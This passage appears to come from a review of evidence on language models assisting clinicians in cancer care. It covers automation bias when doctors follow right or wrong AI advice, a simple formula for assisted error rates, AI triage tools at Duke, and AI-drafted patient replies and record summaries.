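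The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination, meaning information that AMIE had made up, in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described a heart-muscle abnormality that did not appear in the scan report, then withdrew it when the doctor asked. A doctor who failed to notice a hallucination would not have reported it, so this evidence cannot support O'Sullivan and colleagues' conclusion that doctors overseeing the system identify most hallucinations.

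The supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* gives another reason for doubt. One cardiologist reported no hallucinations and said that AMIE saved more than half the usual time in 93% of cases. Another reported significant hallucinations in 30% of cases and said that AMIE caused delays in 70%. Each assessed only about a dozen patients, and they did not use AMIE on the same patients. Still, a gap that wide suggests that some of the nine cardiologists checked AMIE's output much more closely than others.

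The trial probably tested AMIE's help under favourable conditions. General cardiologists already know a lot about hearts, so they are more like a general oncologist seeing a patient with a rare tumour than a family doctor seeing one with breast cancer. The patients had already had most of their tests, and the doctors worked from records, so no patient's care changed. The subspecialists who judged the assessments also came from the clinic where the researchers had tuned AMIE's instructions, although none of these subspecialists had done the tuning.

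### Advice with planted errors

None of these trials inserted errors on purpose, so they reveal little about how often doctors follow bad advice. The Pakistani trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did insert errors. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

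About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group would have been right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The errors would then have reduced correct diagnoses in those cases by nearly a third compared with the first group. Some doctors in the first group were right only because ChatGPT had given them the answer, so the share of doctors in the second group who abandoned a correct diagnosis of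 their own was probably smaller.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In the altered set, half the recommendations were wrong, far more than a good model would get wrong. Doctors who spotted one bad error may have become warier of the rest, and they would have less reason to be wary of a model that is right nine times out of ten.

### Evidence from cancer care

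Oncology researchers have mostly tested the models rather than the people using them. Hao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making*, reviewed 56 studies published up to May 2024 and found that most relied on datasets and automated marking, with an emphasis on accuracy. A newer study of liver cancer, *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), compared the treatments that junior and intermediate physicians chose for written cases before and after seeing a model's advice. This design cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of thinking about the case a second time, and the physicians were not family doctors.

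The best measurements of how doctors respond to right and wrong advice come from dermatology, which includes skin cancer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system called CORA that shows the source passages behind each of its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

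The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 35.4% of cases. The 35.4% figure is based on only 48 decisions, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 50%, but it is similar to the rough estimate from Pakistan.

Two studies of cancer pathology found lower rates, but both used programs that read images rather than language models. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to the patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). The rate was this low mainly because the program made only 120 wrong predictions. Pathologists adopted one in ten of those to the patient's detriment.

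In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw a program's estimate. Their estimates moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and from the wrong side to the right in 29. Time pressure, which a busy clinic would add, did not make changes from right to wrong more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Non-specialists would probably catch fewer errors, since the pathologists were specialists in what they were checking.

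### Who gains from the help

A simple formula shows how these rates combine. Let h be the share of decisions that the clinician would get wrong alone, and m the share that the model gets wrong. Let a be how often she takes correct advice when she would have been wrong, and f how often she follows wrong advice when she would have been right. If her errors and the model's are independent, then

Assisted error = h(1 − m)(1 − a) + hm + (1 − h)mf

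Suppose a clinician would get 300 of 1,000 decisions wrong (h = 0.30) and the model gets 10% wrong (m = 0.10). The model has the right answer for 270 of her 300 errors. She accepts it 60% of the time (a = 0.6), which corrects 162 errors and leaves 108 of the 270 uncorrected. The first term of the formula counts these.

The model is also wrong on the other 30, which are the second term. Of the 700 decisions she would have got right, the model is wrong on 70. She follows it on half of those (f = 0.5), so the third term is 35 new errors. The total is 173 errors, so her error rate falls from 30% to 17.3%.

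If a clinician who is wrong only 5% of the time uses the same model and everything else is unchanged, the model corrects 27 of her 50 errors in 1,000 cases but adds about 48 new ones, so her error rate rises to 7.1%. With these values, the model reduces errors for clinicians whose error rate without it is above about 8.5% and increases them for clinicians below that rate.

A clinician can be on different sides of that line for different tasks. The HER2 physician may often be wrong about the order of breast cancer treatment but hardly ever about a chest infection, so the same model could help her with the first and harm her with the second. For emergency stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports the pattern that the formula predicts. Non-specialists' share of correct treatment decisions rose from 60.0% to 84.6% with a model's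 support, while expert specialists showed no significant gain.

The next table shows what happens to the two clinicians when one or two of the values change.

| Situation | Clinician wrong 30% of the time alone | Clinician wrong 5% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values (m = 0.10, a = 0.6, f = 0.5) | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| She takes more of the good advice (a = 0.8) | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| She follows less of the bad advice (f = 0.25) | 15.6% | 4.7% |
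| She is warier of all advice (a = 0.4, f = 0.25) | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| She accepts everything (a = 1, f = 1) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| The model is wrong more often (m = 0.40) | 33.2% | 22.2% |

If the model is wrong only a third as often as the weaker clinician, she gains more from taking more of its good advice than from catching more of its bad advice. She would even do best by accepting all the model's advice, since her error rate would then equal the model's. Critics object that she cannot check the answers, but in this case that does less harm than rejecting good advice.

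But if the model is wrong more than about 34% of the time, the weaker clinician is also better off without it. Some oncology studies have found higher error rates, including the lung cancer study in which the best model chose the oncologists' treatment in only 36% of cases, although the study's strict marking probably overstated the errors.

The formula also assumes that the model is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the clinician finds difficult. Counts reported by Chanda and colleagues show that CORA was wrong on 9% of the questions that doctors had answered correctly by themselves, but on 20% of those they had got wrong. With the rates from that study, the formula gives an assisted error rate of 15.9%, slightly below the actual 17.4%. Part of the gap arises because doctors and CORA tended to fail on the same questions. The rest comes from six decisions in which a doctor dropped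 a right answer that CORA shared, which the formula does not allow for.

It also treats every error as equally bad. In the first example, the model's help removes 162 errors and adds 35. If each added error did five times as much harm as each one removed, patients would be worse off despite the lower error rate. That could happen if the clinician's own mistakes were mostly unnecessary tests, while the model's included sending patients straight to surgery when they needed drugs first. NOHARM weights errors by severity for this reason, and the physicians in that study still did better with AI.

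The share of good advice taken (a) and the share of wrong advice followed (f) will differ between clinicians and between kinds of error. Someone who knows little oncology probably follows wrong advice more often than a dermatologist answering questions about skin. Even if the non-specialist followed all the wrong advice and took only 60% of the good advice, her error rate would be 20.8%, well below the 30% she started with.

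### A first opinion, visible sources and training

The table also helps judge remedies. Anything that makes clinicians more suspicious of the model is likely to lower both a and f, which hurts the clinicians who stand to gain most. A good remedy would help clinicians tell right advice from wrong.

One proposal is for clinicians to commit to their own plan before seeing the model's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This is reassuring about both orders, but it does not establish that it is safer for the clinician to answer first.

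Doctors can still defer to advice after giving their own answers. The dermatology physicians had all recorded answers before seeing CORA's, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct ones that CORA contradicted. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also made initial estimates. In an earlier AMIE study, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), general cardiologists assessed patients alone, then revised their answers two months later while viewing AMIE's. No doctor in that study saw the advice first, so it cannot show how the order affected their answers.

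Writing down an opinion before seeing the model's may help more with omissions, which these experiments did not test. If a physician has already noted that her patient needs a marker clip in the tumour, she will probably keep it in her plan when the model doesn't mention one. If she reads the model's plan first, she may never think of it. This step helps only with things the clinician already knows, and it takes a minute or two per case.

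Visible sources are a more popular safeguard, but the evidence on them is mixed. In the CORA study, they were a useful signal on average. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Doctors also took up correct advice more often when they found a source convincing (76.9% of cases) than when they found none convincing (34.0%).

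Doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when none did. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that were about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer. The NCCN patient booklet's line about surgery being the main treatment would be such a passage for the HER2 physician.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random, so doctors who already doubted an answer may have been quicker to dismiss its sources. When the sources appeared supportive, doctors still corrected 93 of their own errors by following CORA and made 15 new ones, so hiding the sources would be a poor response. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when the search found little, or that show whether a passage proves the answer or is only on the same subject.

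Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Training is the remedy with the least evidence behind it so far. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training, far more than most hospitals could spare, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because all of them were trained, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also enrolled only trained participants. To measure the effect of training, researchers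 would have to give trained and untrained doctors the same mix of correct and incorrect advice.

Such training usually teaches doctors to be sceptical of AI, but the under-use in NOHARM suggests that it should also encourage them to use good advice. Many of the American generalists never opened the chat window, and others read good recommendations and left them out. A course that raised non-specialists' use of good advice (a) without raising their acceptance of bad advice (f) would help them more than one that only taught them to doubt AI.

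Developers can also reduce the number of bad answers that reach the clinician. Wu and colleagues had one model review or combine the answers of others, and the advice improved when a strong model did the final review. Groups of models from different companies did better than a single company's model reviewing itself, probably because they did not all make the same mistakes. This lowers m without relying on the clinician to notice errors.

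## Can a model safely help decide who needs a specialist, and how soon?

Triage in cancer care covers three decisions. A family doctor decides whether a symptom needs an urgent cancer referral. A cancer centre decides which new referrals to see first and which specialist should see them. A nurse or emergency physician decides whether a patient on treatment who reports a symptom needs care today. AI systems at Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina already handle part of the second and third decisions, but the reported results mostly cover speed and workload, with little data on missed emergencies. For now, the safest arrangement is to let a model raise a case's urgency but allow only a clinician to lower it, although this can overload clinics that are already full.

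### A symptom in primary care

When a family doctor misses a cancer, the patient may not return for weeks or months. A false alarm puts a healthy person through scans, worry and perhaps a biopsy, and takes an appointment that someone with cancer could have used.

A tool's sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it clears. If 10,000 people have symptoms that might mean cancer and 300 of them have it, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity finds 285 of the 300 and misses 15. It also raises 1,940 false alarms among the 9,700 people without cancer. About 13% of the 2,225 people it flags have cancer, compared with about one in 500 of the 7,775 it clears.

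These shares depend on how common cancer is among the clinic's patients, as well as on the tool. If only 100 of the 10,000 had cancer, fewer than one in twenty of the people flagged would have it.

Language models tend to advise people to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) tested four models on 227 questions the public had sent to online doctors. The questions covered all of medicine, and no clinician used the answers. A doctor and a psychologist rated 40 questions as highly urgent, 110 as needing an ordinary appointment and 77 as suitable for self-care or a later visit. The models advised consulting a professional in 97% of their answers, and generally did so more strongly for the more urgent questions.

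The 97% partly reflects low specificity. GPT-4o told people outright to see a doctor in 88% of its answers, or about 200 of the 227. Even if those 200 included all 150 people who needed an appointment, about 50 of the 77 who did not need one received the same advice. The 97% also doesn't measure sensitivity to emergencies, because advice to make an appointment counts towards it even if the person should have gone to hospital that night.

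A test of referral for possible oral cancer had more worrying results. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that Gemini was right in 90.0% of cases and Grok in 92.1%, but under-referral occurred in high-risk scenarios. Average accuracy can hide this problem, as high concordance can, because when few patients need urgent referral, a model that refers nobody is still right in most cases. The review also reports about 80% accuracy on questions about chronic cough, which is occasionally a sign of lung cancer, but the answers often left out important information.

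Neither test shows what a clinician would do with the advice. In the cardiology trial described earlier, AMIE's help made no clear difference to general cardiologists' decisions about who needed a specialist centre.

### When the tool clears a patient

Suppose family doctors working alone would refer 80% of the 300 people with cancer in the example and miss the other 60. The tool misses 15. If the doctors still use their own judgment on the people the tool clears, they refer 12 of those 15 and miss three. If automation bias leads them to accept every all-clear, they miss all 15.

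Even then, patients are better off than without the tool. The greater danger is that the tool performs worse in the clinic than it did in testing, for instance because nobody entered the patient's weight loss. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, it would miss 90 cancers. Doctors who kept using their own judgment would catch 72 of these, but those who relied on the tool would miss all 90, which is 50% more than they missed before they had it.

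Doctors would be slow to notice the cancers the tool missed, because nearly 99% of the people it cleared would still be free of cancer. A doctor could see the tool proved right for months before a patient came back with an advanced tumour.

These figures assume that the doctors and the tool miss different patients. In practice, both are probably worse at assessing vague symptoms such as tiredness, so the doctors would catch fewer of the patients the tool missed.

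### Ordering referrals at a cancer centre

Patients referred to a cancer centre often already have a diagnosis, and the risk is that they are placed too far down the queue or sent to the wrong specialist. As described earlier, patients who wait longer for surgery are more likely to die. A false alarm also delays other patients, because it gives an early appointment to someone who doesn't need one.

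Duke's Oncology Access Assistant uses a language model to help decide which provider a new patient should see, and how soon. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped build it, a coordinator who books new patients enters the patient's record number, and the software collects 18 months of notes, scan reports, pathology and laboratory results, including notes from other hospitals. The model then applies the centre's scheduling rules, names a provider and a time window, and cites the evidence for its choice. The coordinator reviews this before booking. The tool went live for breast cancer on 3 March 2026.

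Before that, the team tested it on 30 past cases for which its own clinical leads had worked out the right answer, and it got 29 right. Thirty cases are too few to show that it is 97% accurate, since a tool that is really about 83% accurate could plausibly do as well. At 83%, it would have been wrong for about 13 of the 77 patients it handled in its first three weeks. The one error involved ambiguous wording about how recent a patient's imaging was. The institute does not say whether that error would have delayed the patient, or how often coordinators make similar mistakes without the tool.

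It does estimate that the tool saved 15.74 hours over those 77 patients, by answering in 14 seconds where a coordinator would take 10 to 15 minutes. That total equals 12.5 minutes minus 14 seconds for each patient, so it allows no time for checking the answers. If the coordinator spent five minutes checking each one, the saving would fall by about 6.4 hours.

Even so, this is one of the more promising uses of a model in triage, because the centre has written rules for the model to apply and the person checking its answer used to do the same task by hand. A family doctor checking a model's advice about a HER2-positive tumour has neither advantage.

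### A symptom during treatment

A man ten days into a cycle of chemotherapy feels shivery and has a temperature of 38.4 °C. He may have a cold, but if his white blood cells are low, he may have an infection that could kill him. He needs a blood count and probably antibiotics within an hour or so of reaching hospital. If it is a false alarm, he loses a night's sleep and the emergency department loses a bed for a few hours. A hospital should accept many false alarms to prevent one death, but a phone line that sent in every tired patient would soon fill the department.

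Some services already use software for the first step of triage. A commentary in Targeted Oncology (2026) describes Remi, a chatbot from Reimagine Care that patients can text at any hour. Remi asks about the symptom and grades it on the standard severity scale for side effects of cancer treatment. Anything moderate or severe goes immediately to an oncology nurse or an advanced practice provider, a clinician with further training. *Reimagine Care Pitches a "Travel Desk" for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) reports that one large Texas practice has extended the service to patients receiving CAR T-cell therapy, which uses modified immune cells.

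Fever shows why severity alone is a poor guide to urgency. The standard scale counts a temperature of up to 39 °C as mild but fever with a very low white cell count as severe, and a patient at home does not know his count. Any system that uses the scale therefore needs a separate rule that sends every fever during chemotherapy to a clinician. A simple program can apply that rule, but a language model might help when a patient doesn't mention a fever and writes only that he feels shivery and has taken paracetamol, which can lower his temperature.

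Tests of language models have not closely matched this situation. In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave five chatbots 100 questions from a Chinese nursing exam book. DeepSeek got all 19 emergency and critical care questions right, ChatGPT got 18 and Qwen got 12. The chatbots also answered 33 questions based on oncology nursing cases. Two experienced nurses gave these answers median scores of 10 to 11.5 out of 12, but agreed only moderately with each other.

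No nurse used the answers to make a decision. An exam question also supplies the facts, whereas a nurse on the telephone has to get them from a frightened patient. A high mark therefore does not measure how many urgent callers a chatbot would tell to wait. The ASCO Post's *Prompting Strategies Improve Symptom Monitoring in Childhood Cancer Survivors* reports that researchers at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital used language models to judge symptom severity from conversational data, which is closer to real speech. But their subjects were survivors of childhood cancer, and a fever is rarely as dangerous for someone who finished chemotherapy years ago as for a patient still receiving it.

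### The Duke voice agent

*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 3 December 2026) reported that Duke would extend an AI voice agent to all eight of its cancer locations. Ellipsis Health's agent, Sage, talks to patients who call, collects information and filters out non-clinical requests such as scheduling. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reported that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26% in the pilot. The expected saving is 7,200 staff hours a year, or three to four full-time posts.

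Those figures do not measure whether urgent callers reached a nurse in time. For every 1,000 calls, about 490 that used to go straight to a nurse now go elsewhere first. If one in a hundred of those callers had an urgent symptom, the safety of about five patients would depend on the agent noticing it. Diverting calls could also make patients safer, since a nurse with fewer scheduling calls can answer someone with a fever sooner. The share of calls diverted is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

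Nurses apparently still take the urgent calls, because Yesil says the agent is meant to free them for patients with acute side effects or sudden complications. He does not explain how the agent recognises such a call or how long the caller then waits. He makes the same objection to the pilot's measure, and recommends that hospitals track whether the agent escalates the right patients and what happens to them afterwards.

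Sage may take on more clinical judgment in future, as Ellipsis Health has announced a partnership to add another company's symptom-triage protocols to it. Deciding that a cough can wait until Monday is much harder than recognising that a caller wants to move an appointment, so a hospital that adopted such a feature could not rely on a pilot of the easier task.

### AI-updated symptom pathways

A model can also help before any patient calls, by keeping symptom pathways up to date. A symptom pathway is a flowchart that takes a clinician from a complaint, through a few questions, to an action. Yackel, Halpenny and colleagues (2024), for example, developed pathways for constipation and fatigue in patients with cancer and tested their usability. Experts have to revise such pathways whenever the guidelines change, which is slow.

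A comparison reported in November 2026 tested whether AI could revise the pathways for pain, fatigue and depression in patients with cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Matches Expert Algorithms in Cancer* (2026) reports that the AI updated the pathways reliably and matched the experts' recommendations, and that its errors were omissions rather than unsafe advice.

That distinction offers limited reassurance, because omissions can also cause harm. A pain pathway that leaves out the question about weakness in the legs contains no unsafe advice, but a nurse following it could miss a tumour pressing on the spinal cord, which can paralyse a patient within days. A depression pathway without a question about suicide has the same fault. An expert can review a pathway once, without time pressure, before anyone uses it, which is a much better check than asking a busy nurse to spot an omission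 during a call. But if the expert misses a gap, every patient on the pathway is exposed to it. The comparison measured agreement with experts on three symptoms that seldom need action within the hour, so it is weak evidence about fever.

### Raising or lowering urgency

A hospital can limit the harm from a model's mistakes by restricting what the model's advice can change. The next table uses the same 10,000 people with symptoms. We assume that doctors working without the model refer 80% of the people with cancer and 10% of those without, and that doctors' errors are independent of the model's.

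| Who gets an urgent referral | Cancers referred | Cancers missed | People referred without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the doctor would refer | 240 | 60 | 970 |
| Anyone the tool flags | 285 | 15 | 1,940 |
| Anyone either of them would refer (the tool can only raise urgency) | 297 | 3 | 2,716 |
| Only people both would refer (the tool can only lower urgency) | 228 | 72 | 194 |

A tool that can only raise urgency finds 57 more cancers than doctors alone. Even if it performed worse than expected, with a sensitivity of 70%, it would still bring the total found to 282, whereas a tool that could only lower urgency would cut the total to 168. A tool that only raises urgency cannot cause doctors to miss a cancer as long as they still refer everyone they would have referred without it. It could cause them to miss cancers if they start to treat the absence of a warning as an all-clear.

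The tool would also refer 1,746 more people without cancer than the doctors did. A clinic built for the doctors' 1,210 referrals would receive 3,013. The warnings would be easy to ignore, because when the tool flagged someone the doctor had meant to send home, it would be right about one time in 32. *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology*, a review, draws lessons from a project that built a symptom tool into two electronic record systems. One is that clinicians tire of frequent alerts that are usually wrong, so each alert should be useful and come with a specific action. The review also recommends that a clinician verify any decision that could do harm if wrong, which would include telling a patient to wait.

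There is still a case for letting a model lower urgency in some places. In the table, this spares 776 people an unnecessary urgent referral and misses 12 more cancers, or about 65 people spared for each extra cancer missed. Where the clinic is overwhelmed, the shorter queue might help the other 228 patients with cancer enough to justify the 12 extra missed cancers.

The danger of a triage mistake depends largely on whether anyone can correct it in time. A doctor who accepts a model's advice that a lump can wait can book another examination in two weeks. There is often time to reassess pain and fatigue during treatment too. In a large trial called E2C2, patients rated such symptoms from 0 to 10. They received automated self-help advice for scores of 4 or more and help from a care manager for scores of 7 or more. According to the Mayo Clinic, two or three full-time care managers and a fifth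 of one physician's time supported more than 50,000 participants. A patient whose score was too low one month could report a higher one later. But a man with a fever and no white blood cells may die before anyone corrects the mistake, so a model should never be able to lower the urgency of his call.

For slower problems, under the review suggested earlier, a specialist would confirm the 788 decisions to lower urgency in the example. At ten minutes each, this would take about 131 hours, compared with 394 hours to see the same people in half-hour appointments. That would free a good deal of clinic time, provided the specialist could recognise the 12 patients with cancer from their notes alone.

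## Are drafting and record review safer than giving advice?

Drafting seems safer than giving advice because a clinician reads and corrects the text before anyone acts on it, but how much this protects patients depends on the document. A clinician can check a case summary, or the history in a referral letter, against the record it restates. A treatment plan or a reply to a worried patient contains a clinical judgment, which the clinician cannot verify from the record alone. In experiments with replies to patients, doctors tended to keep the draft's content, and primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of planted errors.

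Clinicians who have access to a model already use it mostly for drafting and record review. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the record system of a Belgian university hospital. In a pilot with 28 physicians, summarising, finding information and drafting notes made up more than 70% of its use. After the hospital opened it to all staff, 1,028 people used it over five months, but the volume of feedback fell. A hospital therefore cannot count on its clinicians to report the errors they find.

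### Replies to cancer patients

Chen, Guevara and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on drafting in cancer care in 2023 (*The effect of using a large language model to respond*, 2024). They used GPT-4 to invent 100 patients with cancer, each with a message to the doctor, and an oncologist corrected them. Six radiation oncologists in Boston each answered 26 messages without a draft, then edited GPT-4's drafts for another 26 without knowing who had written them. They thought a human had written 31% of the drafts.

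The doctors considered 58% of the drafts fit to send unedited and felt the draft made them more efficient in 77% of cases. But in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) they judged that sending the draft unedited risked severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it risked death. Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was, and few got the medical facts wrong. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the study took place, reports that these drafts most often failed to tell the patient to get immediate care.

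The edited replies were more like the drafts than like the doctors' own replies. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Both the drafts and the edited replies contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, and less often told the patient to come in or promised that the doctor would do something.

Agreement between doctors on what a reply should contain also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement. It would not have risen if the doctors had used the drafts only to phrase their own assessments. Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors may have adopted the model's assessment, which would be a form of automation bias.

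Some of that agreement may be harmless. Two doctors who both leave in a paragraph about skin care will agree more than two who write a couple of sentences each, even if neither has changed a decision. It matters more whether the drafts made doctors less likely to send a patient for urgent care. The 2023 preprint of the study, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, found a difference in that direction, but it was statistically significant in only one of two analyses of the replies. The doctors also rewrote the drafts they considered harmful more heavily than the rest, often adding words such as "to come in". So they caught at least some of the harmful drafts, but they were specialists answering questions in their own field.

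Models have since improved. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients without knowing the source of each draft. Drafts from Epic's record system averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 for a system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected to edit the newer systems' drafts less. The study did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

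Models still appear to struggle with asking patients for more information. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with individual clinicians' replies and found that this was the models' greatest difficulty. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, told Patient Care Online (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026) that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". If a patient on chemotherapy writes that he feels shivery, the most useful reply may be a question about his temperature. A doctor who reads a kind, complete-looking draft has to notice that the question is missing.

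### Drafts with planted errors

Chen and colleagues measured how dangerous the drafts were, and a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues directly tested whether doctors would correct errors in such drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

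The simulation had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch, so it cannot show whether patients would have received worse replies than usual. It was also small, with twenty physicians and four errors. But the physicians were generalists checking text in their own field, and a family doctor checking a reply about cancer drugs would probably do no better.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did include writing from scratch. Nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing their own replies, editing a model's drafts or telling the model what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers again saw automation bias. Giving the model instructions took less effort than editing by hand but introduced errors. In much of the editing, the doctors used their knowledge of local practice, which the model lacked, to adapt generic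 answers. The study is more a follow-up to Biro and colleagues' simulation than a repeat of it, because cataract surgeons are specialists and the study did not centre on planted errors.

In several early live pilots, clinicians used between 12 and 20% of the messages that AI drafted for them, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covered 23 studies. In one pilot, doctors felt less burdened, but the time they spent reading and writing did not change. In another, reading took longer.

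Dangerous drafts do less harm when doctors use few drafts, but doctors could use more as the drafts improve. Suppose patients send 1,000 messages and 7.7% of the drafts are dangerous, as in the Boston study. If doctors use a fifth of the drafts and miss the danger two-thirds of the time, they send about ten dangerous replies. If a better model cuts the dangerous share to 2% but doctors use 80% of its drafts, they send about 11. This calculation assumes that doctors discard good and bad drafts equally often, which is too pessimistic, and that they check better drafts as carefully as poor ones, which is probably too optimistic.

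*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a doctor who changes little may have received an accurate draft or may not have read it closely, so hospitals may not be able to judge the safety of drafting by counting edits alone.

### Summaries of the record

The evidence is better for documents that restate the record. Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* describes a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who gave six open models the pathology reports of 94 patients with lung cancer. Oncologists compared the models' summaries with physicians' summaries for the same patients. The largest difference was in molecular and genetic findings, which the models included more often. Those findings often determine which drugs a patient can have.

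Four of the six models produced more complete summaries than the physicians, with no detectable difference in correctness, according to The ASCO Post's *Large Language Models May Generate Concise, Coherent Pathology Summaries, Reducing Physician Burden*. All six scored higher on automatic measures, but these rewarded similarity to the original report, so a summary that copied long passages could score well. The physicians wrote their summaries for clinical use under time pressure, and may have left out findings that did not affect the next decision. The result is still encouraging for non-specialists, because the internal medicine trainees in the AMIE study rarely wrote complete summaries.

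Summaries have their own typical errors. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese general hospital, found 19 false statements in a model's summaries. Twelve presented old information, such as an earlier test score, as current. Six others were invented, including illnesses the patient did not have, and five of those six were serious. In the Haiphong case, presenting old information as current could have hidden the option of immunotherapy.

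Such errors are rare per sentence but add up across many notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in model-written notes. The models made something up in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of these fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, 100 notes of 20 sentences each would contain about 29 fabrications, about 13 of which could affect diagnosis or treatment.

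Human review can remove many errors of this sort. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicians who reviewed Biro and colleagues' drafts did far worse. A likely reason is that someone reviewing a dictated note can compare it with the recording or a memory of the visit.

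*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which studied summaries inside a hospital record system, concluded that missing information was the main problem and was harder to detect than invented information. It advised physicians to treat a summary as a starting point when time is short. A clinician who needs to be sure that nothing is missing still has to read the whole record, so the summary saves her no reading.

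Careful checking can also use up the time saved on writing. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated a model's drafts for 24 cases about as good as their own work, but their review took as long as before because they still verified everything.

### Errors in oncology notes

A model can also check someone else's notes for mistakes. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports a test in which May and colleagues planted errors in invented cancer records. Some notes contained the wrong chemotherapy regimen, and others contained a laboratory value that contradicted the rest of the record. The table shows the results for complex discharge summaries.

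| Who checked the summary | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% |
| GPT o4-mini-high | 87.8% |
| Oncology specialists, on average | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, a small model run locally | 35.6% |

The two large models found about twice as many errors as the specialists. The small one found fewer than the specialists and missed nearly two-thirds of the errors, so a clinician who assumed that unflagged records were correct could overlook many mistakes. Hospitals can also run the open models in the pathology study themselves, and most of those summarised reports well. This difference may arise because summarising a report requires only its text, whereas noticing a wrong dose requires knowledge of the right one.

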